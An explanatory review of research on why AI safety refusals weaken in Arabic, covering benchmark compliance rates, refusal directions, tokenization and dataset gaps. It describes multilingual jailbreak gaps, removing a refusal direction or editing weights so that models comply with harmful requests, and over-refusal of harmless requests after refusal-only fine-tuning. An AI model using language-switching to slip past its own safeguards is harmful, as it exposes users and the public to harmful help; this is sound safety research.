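# Why AI safety refusals weaken in Arabic: training data, internal representations and tokenization

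## What is a safety refusal, and why might it weaken in Arabic?

A safety refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request because fulfilling it could cause harm. A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which their developers train to refuse requests for help with, say, weapons or fraud and to answer ordinary requests.

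A model can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Its compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it answers. Refusing a harmless request, such as a medical or legal question that shares vocabulary with a dangerous one, is called benign refusal or over-refusal. Researchers need the rates of both failures, because a model that refused everything would have a compliance rate of zero but be useless. A reply that fails to refuse a harmful request is not always harmful. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, had people sort 44 replies in which Arabic-capable models had failed to refuse a harmful request properly. Of these, 25 contained harmful material, 9 mixed a refusal with some harmful material, 6 were confused or off topic, and 4 steered the user towards something safe.

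Models often refuse harmful requests less reliably in Arabic and other languages than in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three open models 572 harmful requests in 14 languages. All three complied more often in Arabic than in English, by three to seven percentage points. However, some models are least reliable in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models (each a model with particular settings) in ten languages, including Arabic. Of these, 22 failed most often in English, including 16 from xAI's Grok family.

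### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). For text, the task is essentially to predict what comes next. When a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and habits of writing in many languages, but it hasn't been trained to recognize which requests to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and to the safety-trained version. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the safety-trained model gave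 none.

Post-training separates those two models, and safety fine-tuning is the part of it that concerns refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with the replies it should give, with refusals for harmful requests and helpful answers for harmless ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces replies and a reward signal based on people's judgements pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of replies, one better and one worse, without a separate reward model. The harmless examples are meant to keep the model from refusing too much. When Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned five Arabic-capable models on refusals alone, all five were refusing more than 80% of harmless requests within 30 training steps.

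Pretraining text comes in many languages, but safety data is mostly English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. Developers who train this way rely on refusals carrying over from English to every other language the model can handle. Refusals do carry over to a considerable extent, or models would comply with harmful requests in Arabic far more often than they do.

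### From the request to the first words of the reply

When a user types a harmful request in Arabic, a component called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary, the fixed set of available tokens, from frequency counts. In byte pair encoding, the usual method, the program starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words therefore end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method serves rare words and low-resource languages poorly for this reason.

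The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers called the token's activation. The activation changes as it passes through the model's layers, a few dozen successive stages of calculation. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a further step transforms the result. The activation of a word fragment at first reflects little beyond the fragment itself, but some layers later it also carries information from earlier words. The activation at the last position before the reply is especially important because the model uses it to compute the first word of its answer. In chat models, this position usually holds a fixed marker that opens the model's turn, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that activations at such markers strongly indicate whether the request is harmful.

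From that last activation the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The first few picks largely settle whether the reply is a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that the safety-trained Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the base model's replies with a stock refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned in pretraining that a sentence that begins by declining goes on to decline. Safety fine-tuning can therefore achieve much of its effect by making a handful of opening words more likely. When Qi and colleagues compared the two models' probabilities token by token, the differences were largest in the first few tokens.

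This lets researchers measure refusal at a single point, the first token of the reply. For each language, Wang and colleagues collected the tokens that typically open a model's refusal, often the word for "I", and compared their probability with that of all other tokens at that position. In a model that replies at once, whatever weakens an Arabic refusal has mostly taken effect by the time the first token appears. The account fits reasoning models less well, because they write out intermediate steps that put much more text between the request and the reply. Qi and colleagues studied small open models from 2023 and 2024 that do not write such steps.

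Researchers mainly use probes and steering to study what happens before that first token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. Steering means adding a direction (a fixed pattern of change across the numbers in an activation) to a model's activations, or removing it, to see how behaviour changes. Probing can show that information is present in the model, but showing that the information affects what the model does requires an intervention such as steering.

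### Written Arabic and its place among languages

Arabic speakers write in several forms. Modern Standard Arabic is the formal language of newspapers, schoolbooks and official documents across the Arab countries. People grow up speaking regional dialects such as Egyptian and Levantine, and now write in them too, especially in messages and on social media. The forms can differ greatly. "What do you want?" is *mādhā turīd* in Modern Standard Arabic, *ʿāyiz ēh* in Egyptian and *shū biddak* in Levantine, with no word in common. Arabizi is informal Arabic written in Latin letters, with digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks, so *marḥaba* ("hello") becomes *mar7aba*.

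A model may therefore receive the same request in spellings that share almost no tokens. Zbib and colleagues built a set of 730 test requests to compare Modern Standard Arabic, Egyptian, Levantine, Arabizi and deliberately noisy Arabic. Refusal behaviour shifted most in Arabizi and generally less in the two dialects. Many results for "Arabic" are based on Modern Standard Arabic alone, so they may be a poor guide to how models handle the Arabic people type to a chatbot.

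Researchers call a language high-resource or low-resource according to how much text exists for training models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten languages, including English and Chinese, each make up more than 1% of it, and six, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, each make up less than 0.1%. Arabic falls between these two groups, along with Korean, Hindi, Hebrew, Thai, Greek and Persian. Refusal rates in this middle group were much closer to those of the high-resource languages than to those of the low-resource ones.

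A language's share of Common Crawl is a stand-in for its share of a model's training text, because developers seldom publish what that text contains. For Arabic, one figure covers every form of the language, though a model may have seen a great deal of Modern Standard Arabic and hardly any Arabizi. The figure also doesn't measure safety data, and a language can have many web pages but almost no examples of a model declining a request.

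### Three explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is that Arabic safety data is scarce. Fine-tuning changes a model only through its examples, so if nearly all the harmful requests in them are in English, the model gets little practice in starting an Arabic reply with a refusal. If this is right, a fairly small amount of Arabic safety data should close the gap, and the gain should presumably appear first in whichever form of Arabic the examples use. Zbib and colleagues machine-translated their harmful training requests into Modern Standard Arabic, so Arabizi prompts can test how far such training spreads. Scarcity would be less likely to be the main cause if the gap survived generous Arabic training, or if a model with no Arabic safety data refused as often in Arabic as in English.

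Another possibility is that all languages share one refusal mechanism, which Arabic requests do not reliably trigger. Wang and colleagues found evidence of a shared mechanism by using English activations alone to identify a refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ. Removing it made models comply more in the other languages as well. A model might represent an Arabic request as harmful and still not refuse it. Aziz and colleagues stress that this looks the same from the outside as a model missing the harm altogether, so counting refusals cannot distinguish the two. If this explanation is right, a probe trained on high-resource languages should still tell harmful Arabic requests from harmless ones, including harmful ones that the model answers, and steering should be able to restore refusals without new training. Wang and colleagues favour a somewhat different explanation,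 in which the signal is already weak when it reaches the mechanism because activations for harmful and harmless requests lie closer together outside English. They did not include Arabic in that part of their analysis, and Aziz and colleagues dispute that weak separation is the whole explanation.

Tokenization may also weaken refusals in Arabic. Arabic can express in one written word what English expresses in several, as in *wasayaktubūnahā*, "and they will write it". Each such form is rarer than the separate English words, so a tokenizer that works by frequency is more likely to split it, which raises fertility, the average number of tokens per word. When the splits don't match the word's meaningful parts, the model's early layers have to reassemble the word before later layers can represent the request, and a badly reassembled word may not be represented as harmful. If so, models should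 refuse a request less often when its words are split more finely, even if its meaning is the same, and a tokenizer with more whole Arabic words should raise refusal rates. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) proposes a related idea, that safety training ties refusal to English token sequences that other languages do not reproduce. This is still a hypothesis. Faruna tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 14 requests in each of four West African languages and found far fewer refusals than in English, but did not test Arabic or compare finer and coarser splits of the same request.

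All three explanations may be true at once, and they are hard to test separately because each is linked to a shortage of text. A frequency-based tokenizer gives fewer whole-word tokens to a language with less text, so it splits that language's words into more pieces. Languages with little web text also tend to have little safety data. A finding that refusal rates fall as resources shrink therefore fits all three explanations and doesn't favour any of them. Restoring refusals with a few hundred Arabic examples might not settle the question either, because the examples may have taught the model something it lacked, or may only have made it easier for an existing sign of harm to trigger a refusal.

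Separating the causes takes experiments that change one thing at a time. Researchers can add Arabic safety data while leaving the tokenizer alone, steer a model without retraining it, or compare requests that mean the same but are split into tokens differently. They also have to check translation quality, since many test sets, including that of Wang and colleagues, are machine translations from English. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular requests became in particular languages, though a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme cases.

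## How much weaker are refusals in Arabic?

Small open models refuse harmful requests somewhat less often in Arabic than in English, and far less often in languages such as Yoruba. In the most direct comparison, Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to put harmful instructions from three public English collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023) into 13 languages, including Arabic. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, has the same 572 test requests in every language, so a lower refusal rate in Arabic can't be due to the requests asking for different things.

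Wang and colleagues gave the requests to Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen2.5 7B from Alibaba and Gemma 2 9B from Google. They translated the non-English replies back into English and used WildGuard, a content-moderation model, to label each reply as a refusal or compliance. The table gives the compliance rates, with languages ordered by their average across the three models.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
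|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| **Arabic** | **6.1%** | **16.3%** | **3.8%** |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
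| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Compliance was 4.2 percentage points higher in Arabic than in English on Llama, 6.7 on Qwen and 3.4 on Gemma. Although Gemma's gap was smaller than Qwen's, Gemma complied nearly ten times as often in Arabic as in English, while Qwen complied less than twice as often. But Gemma complied with only about two of the English requests, so the difference in points is more reliable than the ratio. With 572 requests per language, each gap has a margin of error of roughly two to four points, and all three gaps exceed their margins.

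All three models complied more often in Thai, Japanese and Korean than in Arabic, and Llama also did so in Chinese and Polish. The amount of training text doesn't explain this order. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) sorts 18 languages into four tiers by training data and puts Arabic in the second, with Russian, Korean and Japanese. Yet Llama complied with 3.8% of Wang and colleagues' requests in Russian, 6.1% in Arabic and 29.2% in Korean.

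The gaps are much larger in languages with very little text. When Ifebi and colleagues machine-translated 385 AdvBench requests, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse an average of about 8% of them in the top tier of languages, which includes English and Spanish, and nearly 80% in the bottom tier, which includes Yoruba and Zulu. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open models on 100 pairs of requests and found refusal rates of 83% to 100% in English and 5% to 60% in Somali. An explanation that fits Yoruba or Somali, where refusals can nearly disappear, may not fit Arabic, where models still refuse most harmful requests.

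### The Stanford study of commercial models

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng and colleagues measured similar gaps in commercial models using MultiJail, their set of 315 requests in English and nine other languages, including Arabic. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to less than 1% of the English requests. In the other languages, the average was 10.19% for ChatGPT and 5.96% for GPT-4, with higher rates in languages that have less text online. These results shaped the common view that safety training becomes less effective with distance from English.

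In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University returned to MultiJail with newer models and analysed the results differently. They tested 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), many of them small, cheap versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each model at up to four levels of randomness in word choice, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, for 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 scored the replies from 1 to 5. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe, and anything lower counted as a failure, including a refusal that still gave some useful detail.

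A plain failure rate mixes several things together. A model may fail in Arabic because it is lax in every language, because the request is hard to recognize as harmful in any language, or because of something particular to Arabic. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students, the requests are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer:

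P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

In the first bracket, θ is the model's general safety ability, and δ adjusts that ability for the language in use. In the second, β is the request's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is any further difficulty specific to that request in that language. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. The function σ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The multiplier α is larger for requests that sharply divide safer models from less safe ones.

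If a model's ability exceeds a request's English difficulty by 1 and α is 2.72, its average in the study, the formula gives a 94% chance of a safe reply in English. The average absolute value of τ in Arabic is 0.613. If the request is harder by that amount in Arabic and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 74%, and if it is easier by that amount, the chance rises to 99%. Because gaps in opposite directions can offset each other, a language can have large gaps on individual requests but only a modest difference overall.

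We can't tell from the data alone whether a language is hard in general or many of its requests happen to be hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests whose difficulty seemed most alike across languages, assumed that their τ was close to zero, and measured the others against them. This choice is imperfect, because in simulations modelled on the real data, when half of all requests truly behaved differently across languages, 27% of the chosen ones did too. The estimates for particular requests also depend on the reference language. The lists of the 100 largest gaps under two different reference languages shared, on average, only about 38% of their combined entries.

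Arabic is typical on these measures. Its average τ is the median of the nine non-English languages, which range from 0.537 for Chinese to 0.888 for Javanese. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, 17% to 27% of requests were harder than in English in Arabic and six other languages, compared with 34% in Swahili and 44% in Javanese. None of the 15 largest gaps was in Arabic. Neither translation quality nor request length in tokens accounted for much of τ in the languages tested.

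The model and the request affected whether a reply was safe more than the language did. Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to replies in all languages but one, then used it to predict whether replies in the remaining language were safe. Given one safe and one unsafe reply, the formula gave the safe one a higher probability of being safe 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Models that fail most often in English

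All 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude failed most often in English, 22 in total. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so counting models is fairer. When Zhang and colleagues kept one setting per model, six of the 16 models failed most often in English. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as the older view predicts.

Grok failed often enough to change the overall results. Across its 16 configurations, it failed on 22.0% of English replies and 12.3% of Bengali ones. In the versions that don't reason before answering, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek failed on only about 3% of replies overall, so its reversal involves far fewer failures. With all 61 configurations pooled, English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages, so Arabic refusals were stronger than English ones. Wang and colleagues found the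 opposite in three open models.

Zhang and colleagues do not know why this happens. They considered whether requests first written in English work better in English, but every model family received the same requests and only some showed the reversal. When they repeated the test on XSafety, another multilingual set, they again found 22 configurations that failed most often in English, out of 53. These included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer from Grok, so the pattern depends partly on the test set. Using Arabic as the reference language made little difference, and the count was again 22 of 61.

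Neither a shortage of Arabic safety data nor poor tokenization of Arabic requests can explain why a model would refuse less in English than in Arabic. Refusal rates also depend on how strictly each developer decides a model should refuse in general, and in Grok's case those decisions seem to matter more than whatever weakens refusals in Arabic.

### Newer models and the reports of their developers

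Anthropic now includes Arabic in its routine safety tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers 16 areas of harm in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), 94.67% of the model's replies to harmful requests gave no help with the harm. On claude.ai, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The model refused none of the harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34% of them on claude.ai.

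These figures pool the seven languages, but they still limit how large an Arabic gap could be. If each language had an equal share of the requests and every failure on claude.ai had occurred in Arabic, the Arabic failure rate would be only about 3.3%. The same calculation for the model without a system prompt gives 37%, so a large gap remains possible there. *Section 8*, an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* of April 2026, covers an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reports an overall harmless rate of 97.84% and "minimal differences" between the same seven languages. If that holds for Arabic, the gap in Mythos Preview is probably smaller than in the open models that Wang and colleagues tested.

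In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models in 18 languages, including Arabic. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77.50% for multilingual safety, compared with 91.59% on standard safety benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.00%, compared with 88.06%. The multilingual and standard tests differ in more than language, so language may not explain the whole drop. The multilingual scores also pool all 18 languages, so they don't show how the models did in Arabic.

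### Can these measurements be trusted?

A gap of three to seven points is small enough for measurement errors to matter. The most obvious risk is translation. If Google Translate softens a harmful request, the model may reasonably answer the milder version, and the reply will still count as a failure. Zhang and colleagues found that the Bengali version of a MultiJail request about car theft had become a question about warming a car. That one request accounted for seven of the 15 largest language gaps in their study. Native speakers who checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11% of them. Nobody in the study checked the Arabic translations this way.

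Wang and colleagues checked their translations by machine, translating each request back into English and comparing it with the original. Arabic scored 84.95 for similarity in meaning, below Spanish at 89.68 but close to Korean at 84.11. If poor translation were causing the compliance, Llama should have complied about equally often in Arabic and Korean, but it complied almost five times as often in Korean. Translation errors may still inflate the Arabic rate somewhat, because a similarity score can stay high even when a crucial word changes.

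Machine translation can preserve harmful intent in Arabic very well. In *SalamahBench* (2026), native speakers rated 120 machine translations from Modern Standard Arabic into Egyptian Arabic and gave them 4.98 out of 5 for keeping the harmful intent. The lowest score, 4.59, was for how authentic the dialect was. Translating English into Arabic is a different task, though. Translation models also sometimes refuse to translate a harmful request. The benchmark's developers screened for these refusals, because otherwise the model being tested would receive a refusal instead of the request.

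The reply is also translated back into English for the judge. This is unlikely to distort a short refusal, but it may distort a long reply that mixes warnings with advice. Ifebi and colleagues, who used the same procedure with WildGuard, compared a random sample of its labels with human judgements and found complete agreement. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the replies directly, and two human evaluators agreed with it on all 30 Arabic replies they checked. Thirty replies are too few to establish its accuracy, since a judge that was wrong 5% of the time would often make no mistakes in a sample of that size.

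A larger check compared GPT-5.2 with two other judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 9,450 replies. The judges disagreed about whether a reply was safe in 8.9% of Arabic cases and 9.5% of English ones, so Arabic replies seem no harder to judge. The choice of judge still affects the totals: switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the failure rate of GPT-4o mini from 6.60% to 9.74%, a shift about as large as the Arabic gap on Gemma. But a judge that is equally strict in every language would raise the Arabic and English rates together and leave much of the gap in place. A judge would create a gap only if its errors differed by language, and there is little sign of that in the Arabic evidence.

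Confused replies may also cause errors. WildGuard sorts replies into refusals and compliance, so it may count a muddled or off-topic reply as compliance. As Zbib and colleagues point out, a reply that isn't a refusal is not necessarily harmful. Ifebi and colleagues tried to remove garbled replies before scoring and found almost none, but their filter checked only language, characters and length, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would have passed. This problem is probably worst in languages that a model barely understands, and some of the very high Yoruba rates may reflect it.

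A model can also look safer than it is because it doesn't understand a harmful request and so doesn't help with it. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in Grok, which seemed safer in low-resource languages than in English. They found signs that Grok hadn't understood the request in 2.2% of its replies in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one point. They did not run this check on Arabic.

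Using translated English requests has two further drawbacks. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models to refuse its English requests or close variants of them. That would lower the English compliance rate and widen the gap even if the models had no special weakness in Arabic. Google Translate generally produces Modern Standard Arabic, so PolyRefuse provides little evidence about how models respond to requests in dialect or Arabizi.

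Requests written by Arabic speakers avoid both drawbacks, but they make comparison with English harder. *Jais 3* (2026) reports an Arabic-centred model's refusals on 1,254 harmful requests from AraSafe, a benchmark that native speakers wrote in Modern Standard Arabic and several dialects. Its English results come from other benchmarks with different requests. A difference between the two results could come from the language or the requests, so it can't be used to estimate the Arabic gap. Zhang and colleagues know of no multilingual safety benchmark whose requests are natively written, matched across languages and unambiguous.

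## Is there too little Arabic safety training data?

People who blame weak Arabic refusals on missing data may mean any of three things, each with a different remedy. Models may see too few Arabic examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, which calls for a modest new dataset. They may see too little Arabic text of any kind, which calls for far more pretraining data. Or they may learn refusals from English examples that do not carry over to Arabic, which calls for a different way of training.

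Each claim would also be supported by different evidence. If a small Arabic safety dataset closed the gap, that would suggest the model had seen too few Arabic refusal examples. If the problem is too little Arabic text overall, models built for Arabic should refuse more reliably than multilingual models of similar size, and models with the weakest Arabic should have the weakest Arabic refusals. To test carry-over, researchers can train two otherwise identical copies of a model, one with English safety data and one without. If carry-over is poor, the copy with that data should refuse more in English but hardly more in Arabic. The claims are linked, because Arabic safety examples would be unnecessary if English ones carried over perfectly.

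### Arabic safety datasets

AraSafe is one of the two main Arabic safety datasets, and Jais 3's developers used it to measure refusals. Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly (2025) built it from prompts that 110 people, 74 of them from Egypt and 23 from Syria, typed into a chatbot over three months. The participants wrote more than 120,000 prompts, and the researchers sampled about 12,000 for labelling. Two annotators marked each prompt as harmless or as one of eight kinds of harm. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a prompt was harmful and 82% of the time on the exact label.

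Only 1,258 of AraSafe's 12,141 prompts were harmful. These included 476 about illegal activities but only 29 asking for explicit content and 22 for misinformation. The researchers asked participants to write some of the prompts to test how models handle dangerous subjects, so *SalamahBench* is only partly right to present them as natural user queries. A dialect classifier put 84% of the prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, so AraSafe contains few harmful requests in any one dialect.

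Mubarak and colleagues used AraSafe to test whether models recognize harmful prompts, not whether they refuse them. They asked models to label each prompt and scored the answers by macro F1, which gives harmful and harmless prompts equal weight. GPT-4o scored 89.0%. Of seven smaller models, Qwen3 8B did best with 81.7%, and four scored below 50%, including Gemma 2 9B. Yet Gemma 2 9B refused nearly all of Wang and colleagues' Arabic requests, so a model can label harmful Arabic prompts poorly and still refuse most of them.

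The other main Arabic dataset began as a Chinese one. For *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 2,726 questions on general risks translated from Chinese into English by a native Chinese speaker, then into Arabic by a native Arabic speaker. They also replaced Chinese references with Arab ones, such as the company Tencent with Almarai. A native Arabic speaker then wrote 1,024 questions about sensitive matters in the Arab world, such as politics, human rights and disputed history. The researchers wrote two variants of each, one that makes the question look safer and one that is harmless but keeps the sensitive words. The full set has 5,799 questions, a third of them harmless.

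For the regional questions, whether a reply is safe can depend on who is judging, so Ashraf and colleagues scored replies from both a government and an opposition viewpoint. When asked whether the Lebanese government tolerates corruption for personal gain, the Arabic model Jais denied it and said the government acts against corrupt officials. This reply counted as safe from the government's viewpoint but unsafe from the opposition's. Translating English safety data into Arabic would not provide questions like this, and developers would have to decide what a good answer is before training on them.

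AraSafe and the dataset by Ashraf and colleagues together contain about 5,100 harmful or sensitive requests. Neither includes model replies, so a developer would need to write refusals before using them for safety fine-tuning. Researchers often get Arabic training examples by translating existing datasets instead, as Zbib and colleagues did with BeaverTails, which is in English.

### What developers of Arabic models use

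The first Jais model, released in 2023 by Inception and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, learned its refusals partly from English material. Ashraf and colleagues report that its developers fine-tuned it on Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of harmful requests, and added hate speech detectors and keyword filters to the public service. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) also describes a system prompt, written in Arabic and English versions, that told the model to avoid harmful content. Ashraf and colleagues tested Jais through its public website, so their results reflect the filters and the prompt as well as the model's training.

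Later versions of Jais combine several safeguards too. *Jais 2* (2026) covers safety in data preparation, supervised fine-tuning and the system prompt. According to *Jais 3*, safety examples make up about 0.22% of the tokens used for supervised fine-tuning, or about 90 million of 40.8 billion. Some are translations, and native speakers wrote others. Another part of the mixture, misspelled and confusing questions, has 5,131 examples and makes up 0.007% of the tokens. If the safety examples are about as long, there are roughly 160,000 of them, counting repeats. Jais 3 also started from K2 Horizon, a multilingual model that had already been through post-training, so some of its refusals may come from that model.

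Mubarak and colleagues list a general instruction dataset and preference data for ALLaM, a Saudi model. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes the second generation of a Qatari model, which gained a separate filter called FanarGuard that checks for harm and cultural fit. Such a filter can block a harmful request even if the chatbot's training data contained no Arabic refusals. Reliable refusals from a product in Arabic are therefore weak evidence that its model was trained on plenty of Arabic safety data.

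### Counting safety data by language

Counts of safety datasets show that most are only in English, but they treat each dataset as one unit. A multilingual dataset may have careful native writing in one language and a few hundred unchecked machine translations in another. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, therefore audited language slices, the parts of a dataset in a single language. They studied Hausa, Swahili and French, not Arabic, but the problems they found could affect any language.

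The audit began with 21 named resources that yielded 25 slices, seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. Each dataset counted once, however many languages it covered. A study that retranslated existing prompts and retested models on them did not count as a new dataset. A collection that merged and relabelled older datasets counted once, with the sources of its items recorded. These rules left 20 datasets.

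Swahili had more slices than French but was not better served. One Swahili collection of 101,014 items merged three sets already in the audit, and counting its items as new would have roughly quadrupled the Swahili total. Some slices were also smaller or worse than their descriptions suggested. The TukaBench benchmark paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release contains 300. Another project used the same translation process for Hausa and Swahili and set a minimum quality score of 70. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93.30, but it also released the Hausa ones, which scored 66.37.

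Languages with more web text did not always have more safety data. Onuoha and colleagues checked six categories of harm for data that native speakers wrote or that researchers collected in the original language. French and Swahili each had such data in four categories, and Hausa in two. Swahili had original data on misinformation because of an election project, while French had none. Coverage seems to depend a good deal on which problems local researchers take up. Arabic fits this pattern, since institutes in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates did most of the work on AraSafe and on Ashraf and colleagues' dataset.

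The Chinese set that Ashraf and colleagues adapted extends Do-Not-Answer, the English collection that Jais was trained on. Their 2,726 general questions may resemble requests that Jais had already learned to refuse in English, which would make its Arabic refusals look stronger than they are on unfamiliar requests.

### Does more Arabic text make refusals stronger?

Arabic text is scarce even for a large project. When the developers of Jais 3 continued the pretraining of K2 Horizon in Arabic, they ran out of natural Arabic text long before they reached their planned number of tokens. Natural web text and literature made up about 19% of the mixture, and translated and synthetic Arabic about 38%. The developers also found that filtering rules designed for English web pages removed large amounts of valid Arabic. Still, some models have been trained on a lot of Arabic. Jais 2 was trained from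 scratch on more than 600 billion Arabic tokens and 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and code. The first generation of Fanar was trained on about a trillion tokens, 40% of them Arabic.

If a lack of Arabic text were the main cause of weak refusals, models built for Arabic should refuse harmful requests clearly more often. Zbib and colleagues compared two such models, ALLaM 7B and Fanar 9B, with multilingual ones before fine-tuning any of them. ALLaM refused 86.2% of the harmful AraSafe requests, Llama 3 8B refused 79.6%, Fanar 74.7% and Qwen2.5 7B 69.9%. Despite its focus on Arabic, Fanar refused fewer harmful requests than Llama and more harmless ones (28.8% compared with 10.6%). Fine-tuning on translated Arabic examples later raised every model's refusal rate on harmful requests to about 90% or more. The comparison is rough because the models differ in many ways besides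 their Arabic text, but it gives little support to the idea that more Arabic text is enough.

Another test is whether models with weaker Arabic also have weaker Arabic refusals. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measured general ability in four large open models with P-MMEval, a collection of ordinary multilingual tasks, and safety with MultiJail. The table gives the general scores and the share of unsafe replies. It includes Korean because there is about as much Korean text online as Arabic.

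| Model | General score, English | General score, Arabic | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Arabic | Unsafe, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.8 | 71.7 | 7.9% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.2 | 70.7 | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.6 | 69.9 | 5.4% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.3 | 67.8 | 6.7% | 7.0% | 10.2% |

Of the four models, Qwen2.5's general ability dropped the most from English to Arabic, by 8.5 points, but it gave fewer unsafe replies in Arabic than in English. Llama's ability dropped by 6.1 points, and its unsafe replies nearly doubled. With 315 requests, Llama's increase is the only one that clearly exceeds what chance could produce. These results don't show a link between weak Arabic and weak Arabic refusals, though four models are too few to rule one out.

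### Does English safety training carry over to Arabic?

Safety training has some effect in Arabic, whatever language the training examples were in. Yoon and colleagues compared each of the four models with a copy whose refusals other developers had disabled by editing its weights. With refusals disabled, the share of unsafe replies from Gemma 3 rose from 5.4% to 83.8% in English and from 8.3% to 84.4% in Arabic. The increases were also similar in the two languages for both Qwen models, but Llama's was 22.5 percentage points in English and 18.4 in Arabic. Safety training prevented nearly as many unsafe replies in Arabic as in English on every model except Llama. This does not prove that English training carried over, because the models' developers have not published their safety data, which may have included Arabic.

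Early research suggested that safety training carried over poorly between languages. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that alignment training improved safety more in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, and traced the gap to pretraining. Ashraf and colleagues cite this study when describing Arabic as a lower-resource language in which models are prone to unsafe replies. But Arabic has far more text online than languages such as Hausa or Igbo, so a finding about the lowest-resource languages may apply to it only weakly. The models in the 2024 study were also much less capable than current ones.

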